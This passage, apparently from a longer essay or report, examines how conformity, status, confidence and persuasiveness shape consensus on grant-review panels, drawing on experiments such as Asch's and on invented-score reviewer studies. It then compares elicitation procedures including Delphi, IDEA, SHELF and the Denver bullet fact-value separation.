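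Discussion therefore helps when the people furthest from the truth move the most, which is more likely if somebody can show them that they are wrong. Leech's imagined facts could be checked, since anyone who doubts how many people finished *Thinking, Fast and Slow* can ask to see the survey. But participants who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or at 0.1% can offer only arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 out of 172 of the tournament's shorter-range questions as now having answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. In the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these questions. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100, even if we assume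 that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. The result also doesn't show whether four months of discussion improved the forecasts. That would require comparing each person's first and last forecasts with what happened.

The identity gives a minimum error even when nobody knows the correct answer. If the Abel application had some true merit on NIH's scale, the squared errors of the three panels' final scores must average at least as much as the variance of those scores around their own mean, whatever that merit was. The panels' typical error was therefore at least 12.6 points. For the reviewers' average first scores in the same three panels, the minimum was 5.3 points. The actual error may still have been larger before the discussions than after, because agreement between panels doesn't limit how wrong they can be, and their first scores could all have been wrong in the same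 direction.

This calculation only works if Abel has a single true merit. If one panel cared mostly about originality and another about feasibility, each may have scored Abel correctly by its own priorities. The final scores would then differ because the panels had different members, and a funder would have to decide whose priorities should count before asking which panel was right.

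## How status, persuasiveness and conformity shape a consensus

Ben may raise his rating to match Ana's because he takes her opinion as evidence (informational influence), because he wants to fit in or please her (normative influence), or for both reasons. The ratings look the same in each case. But if he took her opinion as evidence, his new rating draws on what both of them know, whereas if he only wanted to fit in or please her, it repeats her opinion and the funder doesn't learn his.

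### Giving a wrong answer in company

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the clearest case of normative influence, because the participants could see the right answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes the original design. People in a group took turns to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant, who spoke near the end, had to agree with them or contradict everybody. The 123 participants gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of these trials. *Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues) reports that some explained afterwards that they hadn't wanted to "foul up" Asch's results or "arouse anger" in the others.

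Asch's figure is a share of answers, and the share of people who conform at least once can be much higher. In a recent replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the error rate was 35%, but *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that 59% of participants conformed at least once.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with students and others they recruited at the University of Bern. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers, so most of the conformity remained. The remaining conformity may not all be normative, because six of the ten tasks used lines of nearly the same length, and when a task is hard, the agreement of five other people is reasonable evidence that their answer is right.

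Paying people for accurate answers can help separate the two kinds of influence. It should make people who conform out of politeness conform less, and people who are unsure of the answer rely on others more. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment that found both effects. Payment cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, and increased it when the task was hard. The result is fragile because the experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions.

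Another way to separate persuasion from conformity is to ask people for their opinions in private. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, did this with students at Pennsylvania State University. Each participant in the treatment group spent 30 to 45 minutes discussing whether the university should have fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after the police arrested his former assistant for child sexual abuse. Everyone else in the discussion took the opposite view to the participant's. The researchers recorded participants' private opinions before and after, so they could identify anyone who conceded aloud without changing their mind.

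By their count, 33% of these participants changed their opinion because of information that reached them through the group, 10% responded only to social pressure and 10% only to information. The treatment group had 34 members, so each 10% group was three or four people. The largest category is the hardest to interpret because it combines the two kinds of influence. An argument may persuade someone partly because it is good and partly because others in the room agree with it.

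### Scores from reviewers who didn't exist

In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) removed almost every source of normative influence and examined what influence remained. They ran two field experiments in real grant competitions at an American medical school. Applicants to the first competition submitted health problems that computation might help solve, and applicants to the second proposed research on the microbes that live in the human body. In total, 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 proposals, giving 761 evaluator-proposal pairs.

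Each evaluator scored a proposal online, from 1 (worst) to 8 in the first competition and from 1 to 9 in the second. Most then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that the researchers had made up but attributed to other reviewers. In the first competition, the range was always entirely above or entirely below the evaluator's own score. In the second, it was randomly chosen from 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, so it sometimes included the evaluator's score. Evaluators could then revise their scores. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none changed them, so the chance to revise doesn't explain the results by itself.

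Applicants, evaluators and the supposed other reviewers were all anonymous to one another, so an evaluator couldn't defer to a famous colleague, worry about offending one or be swayed by a fluent speaker. The only thing that could persuade an evaluator was a range of random numbers, which couldn't reflect anything about the proposal that the evaluator had missed. Any influence was therefore mainly informational, although Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that people may be so used to fitting in that they do it even when nobody is watching.

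The table gives the average change in points, compared with evaluators whose own score was inside the range they saw:

| | After harsher scores | After kinder scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 723 pairs that saw invented scores | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| The 430 pairs with a first score in the middle of the scale | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| The same 430, comparing evaluators who gave the same first score | −0.66 | +0.50 |

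Lane and colleagues conclude that experts have a negativity bias, because experts lowered their scores more after criticism than they raised them after praise. The first row clearly supports this. In the second row, the two effects differ by only 0.06 points, about as much as their standard errors, so chance could easily explain the difference. The fairest comparison is among evaluators who gave middle scores, because those who gave the top score couldn't have seen kinder scores and those who gave the bottom score couldn't have seen harsher ones.

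Most of the clear asymmetry therefore seems to come from the ends of the scale. Teplitskiy and colleagues, who analysed the first competition separately, found the same pattern. Reviewers raised and lowered middle scores about equally often, but they lowered very good scores 64% of the time and raised very bad ones only 24% of the time.

Evaluators who give very low scores may have good reason to change them less than those who give high scores. A very low score often depends on a particular flaw, which is still there even if other people liked the proposal, and they may not have noticed it. Someone who gave a high score has more reason to look again after learning that others gave low ones.

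The evaluators' explanations suggest that many of them looked at the proposals again. In the second competition, the researchers sorted 286 written explanations by topic. When evaluators saw scores harsher than their own, 84.6% of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its likely impact or its methods. The share was 73.9% when they saw kinder scores and 61.7% when the scores agreed with their own. The remaining comments were mostly short statements of confidence or satisfaction at agreeing with others. One evaluator who had given a 2 and then saw "4–6" kept the 2 and wrote, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

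Another evaluator, who had given a 5 and was shown invented scores of "1–3", dropped to 3 and explained that the applicants had not controlled for a major influence on gut bacteria and that the project would have minimal clinical impact. The objection may well be correct, but the invented scores prompted it, and an evaluator who had seen "7–9" might never have looked for the flaw. A funder who reads only the comment would assume that the flaw had changed the evaluator's mind, without knowing that the evaluator had seen the low scores first.

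### What this does to unusual projects

Lane and colleagues also estimated what would happen with realistic scores. They picked out 160 pairs in which the invented range happened to include the real average of the other reviewers. In this group, 40 scores fell, 14 rose and 106 stayed the same. The scores also drew together, with the average standard deviation falling from 2.18 to 1.92 in the first competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the second. Of the proposals that would have won on the first scores, 40% would have lost on the revised ones. (No applicant in the first competition lost money this way, because the organisers made the awards on the first scores.)

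Because reviewers change low scores less often than high ones, projects that divide opinion are at a particular disadvantage. Suppose two reviewers both give a conventional project a 5, and give an unusual one an 8 and a 2, so both projects average 5. The reviewers then see each other's scores and respond like those in the first competition, so the 8 drops by a point 64% of the time and the 2 rises by a point 24% of the time. On average the unusual project ends at 4.8, while the conventional one stays at 5. Near a funding line, that difference could decide which project is funded. An applicant who understood this would propose something safer, to avoid low scores rather than win high ones.

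This is an inference from how scores moved. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the proposals were or track their outcomes. If the reviewer who gave the 2 had found a fatal flaw, the panel was right to mark the project down. The reviewers in that study also exchanged only scores, and reviewers who can argue may behave differently. In the NIH panels that Martin and colleagues studied, scores got worse after discussion only slightly more often than they improved.

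### Who gives way

Leech worried that evaluators would not be equally "biddable". Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this among 277 medical school faculty in the first competition. Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in 47% of cases, usually by one point.

Women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to change their scores. The difference was largest for applications with mostly male reviewers and disappeared where about 60% of the reviewers were women. Men changed their scores equally often regardless of the mix of men and women. The most highly cited tenth of the reviewers, who had an h-index above 68 (at least 69 papers with 69 or more citations each), were about 24 percentage points less likely than the others to change their scores.

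Differences in knowledge or confidence don't seem to explain this. Men and women reported almost the same confidence in their first scores (4.76 and 4.66 out of 6) and almost the same expertise. Women's scores were no further from the other reviewers' average than men's, and a reviewer's h-index barely correlated with that distance (0.06). Distance from the average is a crude measure of quality, though, since the average may be wrong. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know nothing about the others imagine them, relying on stereotypes about who is likely to be competent. If so, reviewers can still act on their own identity even when it is hidden from their colleagues.

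*Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, an earlier draft by the same team, says that the experiment can't show which group changed their scores too often or too seldom, so we can't conclude that the women gave way too much. By the draft's benchmark, a reviewer who learns of one independent opinion as reliable as their own should move halfway towards it, and further if there are several. If a reviewer gave a 6 and the other scores centred on 4, moving halfway would mean dropping a full point, but reviewers in the experiment moved by only about half a point on average. By that standard, both men and women changed their scores too little, though the women came closer to the right amount, and the most cited reviewers were furthest from it.

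As with repeated averaging, an evaluator who concedes less than the others has more weight in the consensus, whether or not that evaluator is right. A funder may add someone with a different outlook to a panel and find that the decisions hardly change, because the new member gives way more than the others.

It may be hard to predict who will yield. Franzen and Mader measured their participants' intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and main personality traits. Only one trait, openness to new experience, had a convincing link with conformity.

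### Status

A senior or famous reviewer can influence a group without making an argument, because colleagues assume they have good reasons. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a 2022 computer science conference, where reviewers discussed papers in an online forum. The researchers randomly chose which reviewers could see one another's names and which couldn't. They counted professors and other professional researchers as senior, and students and postdocs as junior.

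They then looked at 484 papers that had reviewers of both kinds and checked whose first score was closest to the final decision. This was the highest scorer if the paper was accepted and the lowest scorer if it was rejected.

| Closest to the decision | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 40% | 50% |
| Junior reviewers only | 29% | 25% |
| Both equally close | 31% | 25% |

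The shift towards senior reviewers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some of it may have occurred because senior reviewers wrote a slightly larger share of the reviews in the group with names (63%, against 60% in the other group).

Two details suggest that the names themselves mattered. The meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions, could see everyone's identity in both groups, so their respect for seniority can't explain the difference. Senior reviewers posted less often when their names were visible (0.40 messages per paper against 0.49), so they did not gain influence by arguing more. Junior reviewers posted about as often either way, but the decisions followed their scores less when names were visible.

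Rastogi and colleagues call this influence undue, but they had no measure of which decisions were correct. Senior reviewers may deserve more weight if they earned their standing through work on the subject of the paper they are reviewing. But the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch wrote in 1972 that differences in status shape influence within a group whether or not they are relevant to its task.

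Typing instead of meeting in person may reduce the effect of status. In 1991, Vitaly Dubrovsky, Sara Kiesler and Beheruz Sethna compared groups that met face to face with groups that communicated by computer. Typed discussion carries fewer social cues, which puts members on a more equal footing, and they called this result the equalization phenomenon. The conference reviewers were also typing, yet seniority still made a difference when they could see each other's names, and it might make a larger one in person. Hiding names isn't a complete solution either. Some reviewers told Rastogi and colleagues that well-known researchers had revealed their identities in anonymous discussions to get their way.

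### Confidence

Groups of strangers with no obvious differences in status often make the opposite mistake and treat everyone as equally able. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that people in Denmark, Iran and China gave a partner's opinion almost the same weight as their own, however different their abilities. They did this even when the researchers told them how large the difference was or paid them for accurate joint decisions.

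Confidence should help here, since people who know more can say that they are surer. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people each judged the contrast of briefly shown images. When they disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs in which one partner was much worse at seeing the contrast did not.

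The results fit a model in which each partner conveys only one quantity, the strength of what they saw divided by how unreliable their vision is. That is roughly what people mean by confidence. The listener can't tell from it whether a partner is sure because the evidence was strong or because their eyes are good. Suppose the partners have sensitivities *a* and *b*, where a higher number means less noise, and that they add up their confidence and go with the total. The pair's sensitivity is then

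(a + b) / √2

whereas partners who knew each other's reliability could reach √(a² + b²). If both partners have a sensitivity of 1, the two formulas give the same result, 1.41. If one has 1 and the other only 0.2, the pair reaches 0.85, which is worse than the better partner alone, although the ideal combination would be slightly better at 1.02. On this model, talking helps only if the weaker partner is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger.

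*Making better decisions in groups* notes that members of small groups come to match one another's expressed confidence, which hides differences in their ability. They may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard choice.

Telling everyone to stand their ground wouldn't help. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both partners more self-centred, and their joint decisions got worse. The better partner stopped giving the weaker one too much weight, but the weaker one also became more stubborn. Such pairs need the better member to yield less and the weaker member to yield more, so they have to know which of them is better.

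Every image in these experiments had a correct answer, so participants could learn how accurate their judgments were. Grant reviewers seldom find out whether they were right, so they have had little chance to learn how confident they should be.

### Persuasiveness

Persuasiveness differs from status and confidence, because an unknown and hesitant colleague may have an excellent argument. Persuasive people are most likely to be knowledgeable when their listeners can check what they say. On many grant panels, most members can't check because only two or three have read the application, yet everyone votes.

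Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed 671 scientists who had recently served on panels. One described meetings in which "more vociferous or opinionated" members swayed quieter ones who had given more logical reasons. Another thought that members who hadn't read an application voted with whichever assigned reviewer they liked more. A third had watched a reviewer who knew the subject less well sway the panel. This respondent could correct the reviewer's statements but, not having read the application, couldn't offer a different assessment. A fourth complained that panels tend to accept the primary reviewer's view even when someone dissents, so the review is only as good as that one person's reading.

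These complaints come from a minority. Of the respondents, 88% considered the discussions fair and balanced, and 60% thought they promoted the best science. Only 153 people wrote comments, and those who commented on outcomes were more critical than the rest. But the survey can't show that the majority is right, because fewer than 7% of the scientists invited are in the sample, and an assertive reviewer is likely to remember a discussion as fair.

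Forceful people may also gain influence by speaking first. In a 1987 experiment, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the average of members' earlier views. But people who choose to speak first may also be more energetic or better prepared. In 1992, Suzanne Weisband chose some of the first speakers at random, and they had much less influence than volunteers. However, their groups knew about the random choice, so they may have taken these speakers less seriously.

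Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, avoided this problem at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They chose 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. They reversed the order for the rest. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

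The requests worked fairly well. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.122). The first group should have done better if reviewers follow whoever speaks first. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points in favour of a negative opening to 1 point in favour of a positive one, so any advantage from a positive opening is probably tiny.

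The standard deviation of the scores still fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly moved. So whoever spoke first, these reviewers converged on roughly the average of their first opinions, as the Marie Curie raters did. There was also no sign that low scores were harder to shift, since harsh and kind reviewers moved about the same share of the way towards the average. Reviewers who opened the discussion in the second group had started about 0.8 points below the overall average on a scale from 1 to 6, and they rose by 0.2. Those who opened it in the first group had started about 0.5 points above the average and fell by 0.1. Authors had replied to the reviews before the discussion, which may have softened some of the harsh ones.

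The trial is good evidence against one form of conformity, following whoever speaks first. However, all the reviewers had written a full review before the discussion, which probably made them harder to sway. The trial is weaker evidence about status or forcefulness, because Stelmakh and colleagues varied only the order in which people spoke. A forceful or high-status reviewer may still dominate the discussion when speaking second.

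### When a group should follow one member

If one member of a group knows far more than the others, following that person is a good strategy, and the equal treatment that Mahmoodi and colleagues observed is a mistake. A group has therefore not necessarily failed when everybody ends up agreeing with one person.

Suppose two evaluators make independent errors with variances of 1 and *v*. Their average has a variance of (1 + *v*)/4, so the better evaluator alone is more accurate than the average whenever *v* is greater than 3. If *v* is 9, the average has a variance of 2.5, compared with 1 for the better evaluator. Ideal weights would reduce the variance only to 0.9, so the group loses little by ignoring the weaker evaluator.

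The calculation assumes that the group knows who is better. If it picks the right person with probability *q*, the expected squared error is *q* + 9(1 − *q*), which is below 2.5 only if *q* is more than 81%. A larger gap in ability lowers this threshold, but never below 75%. If the group is right less often than the threshold requires, it should take the average.

So deferring to status, confidence or eloquence makes sense if the sign picks out the better judge more than three times in four. Nothing in the research on grant review suggests that status is that reliable. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' data, the most cited reviewers were no closer to their fellow reviewers' average than anyone else. But all the reviewers were faculty at leading medical schools, and a comparison between professors and novices might give quite different results. A track record on similar questions would be a better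 guide, as would a fact that the others can check, such as the survey of readers that Leech imagined.

Even when evaluators are right to defer to someone, the funder should not count their matching ratings as separate opinions. If five people adopt a sixth person's rating because she knows the subject, the group has one well-informed estimate, and the other five ratings add little to it.

### Giving way on facts and giving way on values

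On a factual question, influence distorts a rating if it moves the rating away from the truth, and the motive matters less. If Ben adopts Ana's probability only to please her, and she happens to be right, the funder gets a more accurate number. The same politeness would do harm on the next project if Ben knew more than Ana.

This test works for values only if value judgments can be correct or incorrect. If they can't, a senior colleague's values are no closer to the truth than a junior colleague's, so accuracy is no reason to defer to the senior one. Deference can still cause problems, because a rating can stop expressing what the evaluator thinks is good, and some people's values can count for more than others' without anyone having decided that they should. If a funder wants a fair compromise among six people's values and four of them keep theirs to themselves, the funder won't get one.

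Informational influence can still be legitimate when evaluators disagree about values. An evaluator who hears a colleague describe life with a disease may come to care more about preventing it, and would say so in private a month later, whereas someone who only gave in to pressure would not. The reason an evaluator changed a rating therefore matters more for values than for facts, which is a problem because the ratings don't show it.

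People seem willing to conform on such questions. Franzen and Mader also asked their participants about Swiss politics, for instance whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. The difference from the 33% for lines is hard to interpret because the tasks are so different. A view about trade unions also includes factual beliefs about what unions do. The panel that rated states of health hardly changed its ratings, but its members disagreed among themselves, so no one faced a united majority.

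Both standards can apply to a single rating, as with the drug trial that Emil rated at 2 and Dana at 100. Suppose Dana has run many such trials, and her estimate of a 10% chance of success is sounder than his estimate of 2%. If Emil defers to her on that point alone, his rating rises to 10, and both he and the funder are better off. If he raises his rating to 100, he has also adopted her view that a year of illness matters as much as a published paper. Her experience of running trials gives her no special authority on that question.

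## Procedures that keep facts, values and social pressure apart

If someone asked Emil for one number for the drug's chance of success and another for how much success would be worth, he could take Dana's word on the chance without adopting her values. He would also feel less pressure to please her if she couldn't see his answers. Several ways of running a panel use one or both of these safeguards, though some still push people towards agreement.

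### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the most reliable consensus it could from a group of experts, according to *The Ecological System of Innovation* (2021). Panels vary the details, but the usual steps are these:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately, ideally with reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. In some versions, people with extreme answers have to justify them, and the facilitator passes on their reasons.
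3. The experts revise their answers privately, and the facilitator may repeat the feedback for several rounds.
4. The facilitator combines the last answers, for example by taking the median.

The experts never meet, so a senior or talkative member can't dominate them. *Forecasting* (2020) credits the anonymity with removing "dominant personalities" effects.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi's accuracy in 1999. *BARD* (2020) summarises their finding that Delphi generally did better than groups that talked freely and better than the combined first-round answers, at least for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. The second comparison matters more to a funder, who can get the first-round average without running more rounds. Delphi could not have beaten that average merely by drawing people towards it, so the people further from the truth must have tended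 to move more.

Researchers could check the answers to these questions within a reasonable time. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) found what seems to be only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy, and warns that accuracy may depend heavily on the experts' skill and on how much detail they exchange between rounds. The value of a research project often takes decades to emerge, so evidence is scarcest for the kind of question that research evaluators have to answer.

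There is a little evidence from grant-making itself. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022), a review of 96 publications, reports that a Delphi panel saved administrative time and led to more funding for innovative ideas by removing "group think". This does not show whether the innovative projects were any good.

Anonymity removes the pressure to please a particular colleague, but not the pressure to agree with the majority. The anonymous reviewers who changed their grant scores after seeing invented ones were in effect taking part in a Delphi round that shared scores without the reasons for them. An expert who learns that others disagree, but not why, can only ignore them or move closer to their scores.

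Some facilitators encourage the second response. In *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015), panel members compared planning criteria in pairs, then saw the first and third quartiles of the group's results, which mark off the middle half, so that they could "align" their judgments. In the sample questionnaire, a member who had given the environment a weight of 0.56 sees quartiles of 0.14 and 0.54 and changes the weight to 0.50. If everyone outside the middle half moves inside it, the spread falls even if nobody has learnt anything. These weights also express priorities, so most of them had no correct figure to move towards.

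Delphi can also make a panel look more confident than it should. *Collective Cognitive Authority* (2012) notes that Delphi studies raise participants' confidence. This increase is reasonable if participants have heard good arguments, but much less so if they have only seen that their answer is now close to the median. A funder who runs a Delphi panel should therefore circulate reasons along with the numbers, or perhaps the reasons alone.

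### IDEA

Written reasons are a slow way to clear up a misunderstanding, and a facilitator's summary may lose the important one. The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, lets people talk but keeps their ratings private. Its name stands for its four steps:

- Investigate: each person studies the question and the evidence and gives a first answer alone. For a quantity, this consists of a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the person is that the truth lies within the range.
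- Discuss: the group sees all the first answers without names and talks about the reasons for the differences. The facilitator tries to make sure that everyone has understood the question in the same way. Nobody has to agree.
- Estimate: each person gives a second answer in private.
- Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers by a formula, often a simple average.

Evaluators choose different confidence levels for their ranges, so the analyst needs to convert the ranges to a common level before averaging them. Suppose an evaluator expects 40 out of 100 grants to produce a useful result and is 50% sure the number will be between 20 and 60. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/50, which gives 8 to 72. This is a rough convention, but without it a narrow range given with low confidence would look more precise than it is.

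The private second answer is the main protection against normative influence. Under IDEA, the NIH reviewers who moved from 4 to 5 after their chair's remark would have given their final scores in private, and the chair would not have known who had ignored him. He could still have persuaded them, which is appropriate if he had a good argument. The protection is incomplete, because people in a small group may guess who gave which first answer, and a reviewer who has defended a 4 aloud may find it hard to write down a 7.

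An experiment with a similar sequence suggests that some discussion is useful. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of a few groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's separate answers. The groups didn't hear one another, so one group's bad answer couldn't mislead the rest. A funder with twelve evaluators might therefore do better with three separate discussions of four people than with one discussion of twelve. However, the result may not apply to grants. If someone remembers a relevant fact about the height of a tower, the others will recognise that it helps, but it is less clear that they would recognise which of them is the best judge of a grant.

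### What an impartial observer would believe

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) requires experts to agree on a judgement, which need not match what any of them believes. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how the drug company GlaxoSmithKline used SHELF for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016, mostly to estimate how well a drug would work in its next trial.

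The experts first get some training in probability and review a file of the evidence. Each then privately describes their belief as a probability distribution. The company prefers to have them do this by building a histogram from chips, with more chips on the values they think more likely. The group then looks at everyone's distributions and discusses the differences. Finally, it tries to agree on the distribution that a "Rational Independent Observer" would hold after listening to the whole conversation.

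The observer gives a stubborn expert a way to compromise without pretending to be persuaded. An expert who still believes that the drug works in 60% of patients can accept that an outsider, having heard three good colleagues argue for 40%, would end up nearer to 45%. To agree on the outsider's estimate, the experts have to decide how much weight each argument deserves, and a forceful colleague can influence that decision too. The method therefore relies on a facilitator who makes sure everyone's view is heard.

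It also relies on the facilitator to keep experts' hopes out of their estimates. Dallow and colleagues found that, when data were scarce, experts without careful guidance tended to describe the effect they wanted to see rather than the one they expected. This is the influence of attitudes on beliefs that Stevenson described. One of the company's remedies was to show experts how often drugs at the same stage of development had succeeded, so that anyone more optimistic had to explain why this drug was different.

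Experts sometimes can't agree even on the observer's view. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that a group may be able to narrow its opinions only to a few distributions, which the analyst then has to use separately or average. Dallow and colleagues report that failure to agree was not a major problem at GlaxoSmithKline, provided the experts could say why they differed.

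Their best example is a trial in a rare disease, for which experts had to estimate how many patients on a placebo would have a flare-up. One physician expected few, because doctors eager to get their patients into the trial might temporarily reduce the patients' usual medicine, causing enough flare-ups for them to qualify. The doctors would then restore the medicine before the trial began, so the trial would fill up with stable patients. Another physician thought the investigators' training would prevent this. The group kept a separate distribution for each account, and the company calculated the trial's chance of success under both.

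If the two chances were 40% and 70%, a single figure of 55% would have described a trial that neither physician expected, and the company's investment board would not have known how to respond. The two figures and the reason for the difference show that better control over admission might raise the chance by as much as 30 percentage points. The team did tighten the wording of the admission rules.

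In another case, the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Two experts who worked in primary care expected patients to respond well to the standard treatment, because they were picturing patients who had never had treatment. Two who worked in specialist centres expected patients to respond badly, because they were picturing patients for whom it had already failed. Once the facilitator explained which patients the trial would recruit, the group agreed. Averaging their first answers would have produced an estimate for a mixture of patients that the trial would not study.

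This evidence comes from the people who ran the sessions, and it shows that the procedure was useful to the company, not that its estimates were accurate. Using an observer also works better for factual questions than for questions of value. An observer who has listened to Dana and Emil may know a lot about drug trials, but won't know how many papers one year of illness is worth, unless that question has a correct answer and their arguments help to reveal it.

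### The Denver bullet dispute

Asking different people about facts and about values can keep the two further apart. The best-known example began in 1974, when the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed bullets. The chief of police recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact, arguing that they would be more likely to stop an armed person from firing back and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. A proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them.

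Both sides brought in ballistics experts to support the bullet they already favoured. The officials were arguing about ballistics, which they didn't understand, and the experts were in effect deciding how the police should treat the public. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their account in 1976, gave each group only the questions it was qualified to answer.

Officials and citizens said how much each of their three aims for a bullet mattered: stopping the person shot from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each aim without having to say which bullet the police should use. A formula then multiplied each rating by the aim's weight and added up the results for each bullet. Hammond and Adelman gave the three aims equal weight.

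The bullet selected using the formula was better at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council both accepted it.

Some invented ratings, in which 100 is best, show how much this settled:

| | Stops return fire | Avoids serious injury | Protects bystanders | Equal weights | 80% on stopping, 10% on each other aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
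| Standard bullet | 30 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 32 |
| Disputed hollow-point | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 71 |
| Compromise bullet | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The compromise bullet beats the standard one on every aim, so anyone who accepted the experts' ratings had a reason to make the change, however they weighted the aims. The choice between the compromise bullet and the hollow-point does depend on values. If the other two aims share the remaining weight equally, the hollow-point wins when stopping gets more than about 56% of the weight. Equal weights are also a value judgment, even if they look neutral.

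The weights also depend on the scale. If 0 and 100 stand for the worst and best bullets available, equal weights mean that moving from the worst to the best matters equally for each aim. If the bullets differ greatly in stopping power but hardly at all in the risk to bystanders, equal weights give a tiny reduction in that risk as much influence as a large gain in stopping power. The range of each scale is a factual matter, so the people who assign the weights need to learn it from the experts first.

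Even when beliefs and values are elicited separately, the theorem still applies, and combining them separately can conflict with a unanimous preference. A funder who averaged Farah's and Goran's values and took the probability from an outside expert would still reject the merger they both wanted. The Denver method violates the Pareto principle in such cases because it ignores what the officials believe about bullets. This seems right when the officials' agreement depends on a mistake about ballistics, but it seems harder to defend when the experts know little more than the people they overrule. If the experts disagree, someone still has to combine their opinions.

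The method also assumes that people can tell questions of fact from questions of value. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) discusses a "science court", where opposing sides argue factual claims before judges. Some critics think that facts and values can't be cleanly separated, but Mazur replies that only blatant statements of value need to be removed. That is a sensible standard for a panel. It would exclude "hollow-points are barbaric" but allow "hollow-points leave wider wounds".

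Values can still enter more subtly, through the burden of proof. Mazur notes that it is hard to show that something has no effect, for example that apple juice is harmless in ordinary amounts. Judges who can't be certain have to decide which side must prove its case, and that is partly a value judgment, like a reviewer's standard of evidence. The experts can state a probability and let whoever sets the weights decide where the burden of proof lies.

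### Choosing what to discuss

A panel with forty applications and one hour can't discuss them all. Leech's advice was to discuss the largest gaps first, but this can waste time on projects that have no chance. In *Value of agreement in decision analysis*, Pape (2017) instead proposes asking how much the panel could rule out by settling its opinion of one option.

His own small example has three people scoring four options on two equally weighted criteria:

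| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on criterion 1 | 6, 94, 68 | 0, 10, 90 | 43, 12, 64 | 38, 78, 84 |
| Scores on criterion 2 | 64, 100, 50 | 0, 36, 62 | 50, 4, 47 | 36, 38, 64 |
| Possible total | 28–97 | 0–76 | 8–57 | 37–74 |
| Total using medians | 66 | 23 | 45 | 58 |

An option's total can range from the average of its lowest scores to the average of its highest. Pape predicts that the group will settle near the median, so the winner should end up with about 66. Option 3 can't reach that even with its highest scores, but the other three can.

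Option 2 has the widest range, so a panel that followed Leech's advice would discuss it first. If the panel settled on 23, it would eliminate only option 2. Under Pape's measure, the panel would instead start with option 4, which has the narrowest range. Everyone scored option 4 above option 2 on the second criterion. If the panel agreed on the median of 38 for option 4 on that criterion, option 2 could score at most 38 on it, and its highest possible total would fall from 76 to 64. Option 4 would end with a total of 58. This one discussion would therefore eliminate both options and leave only option 1.

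In computer simulations with up to 100 options, choosing a single winner this way took 50% fewer agreements than starting with the widest range and 45% fewer than picking options at random, so starting with the widest range was slightly worse than random order. When the task was to choose a set of options within a budget, the savings were 41% and 47%. The simulated panels reached agreement by drawing a number at random from within the range of their scores, so the results show how much time the method saves, not whether it leads to better choices. Wide ranges may still deserve discussion, because they are where one evaluator is most likely to know something the others don't.

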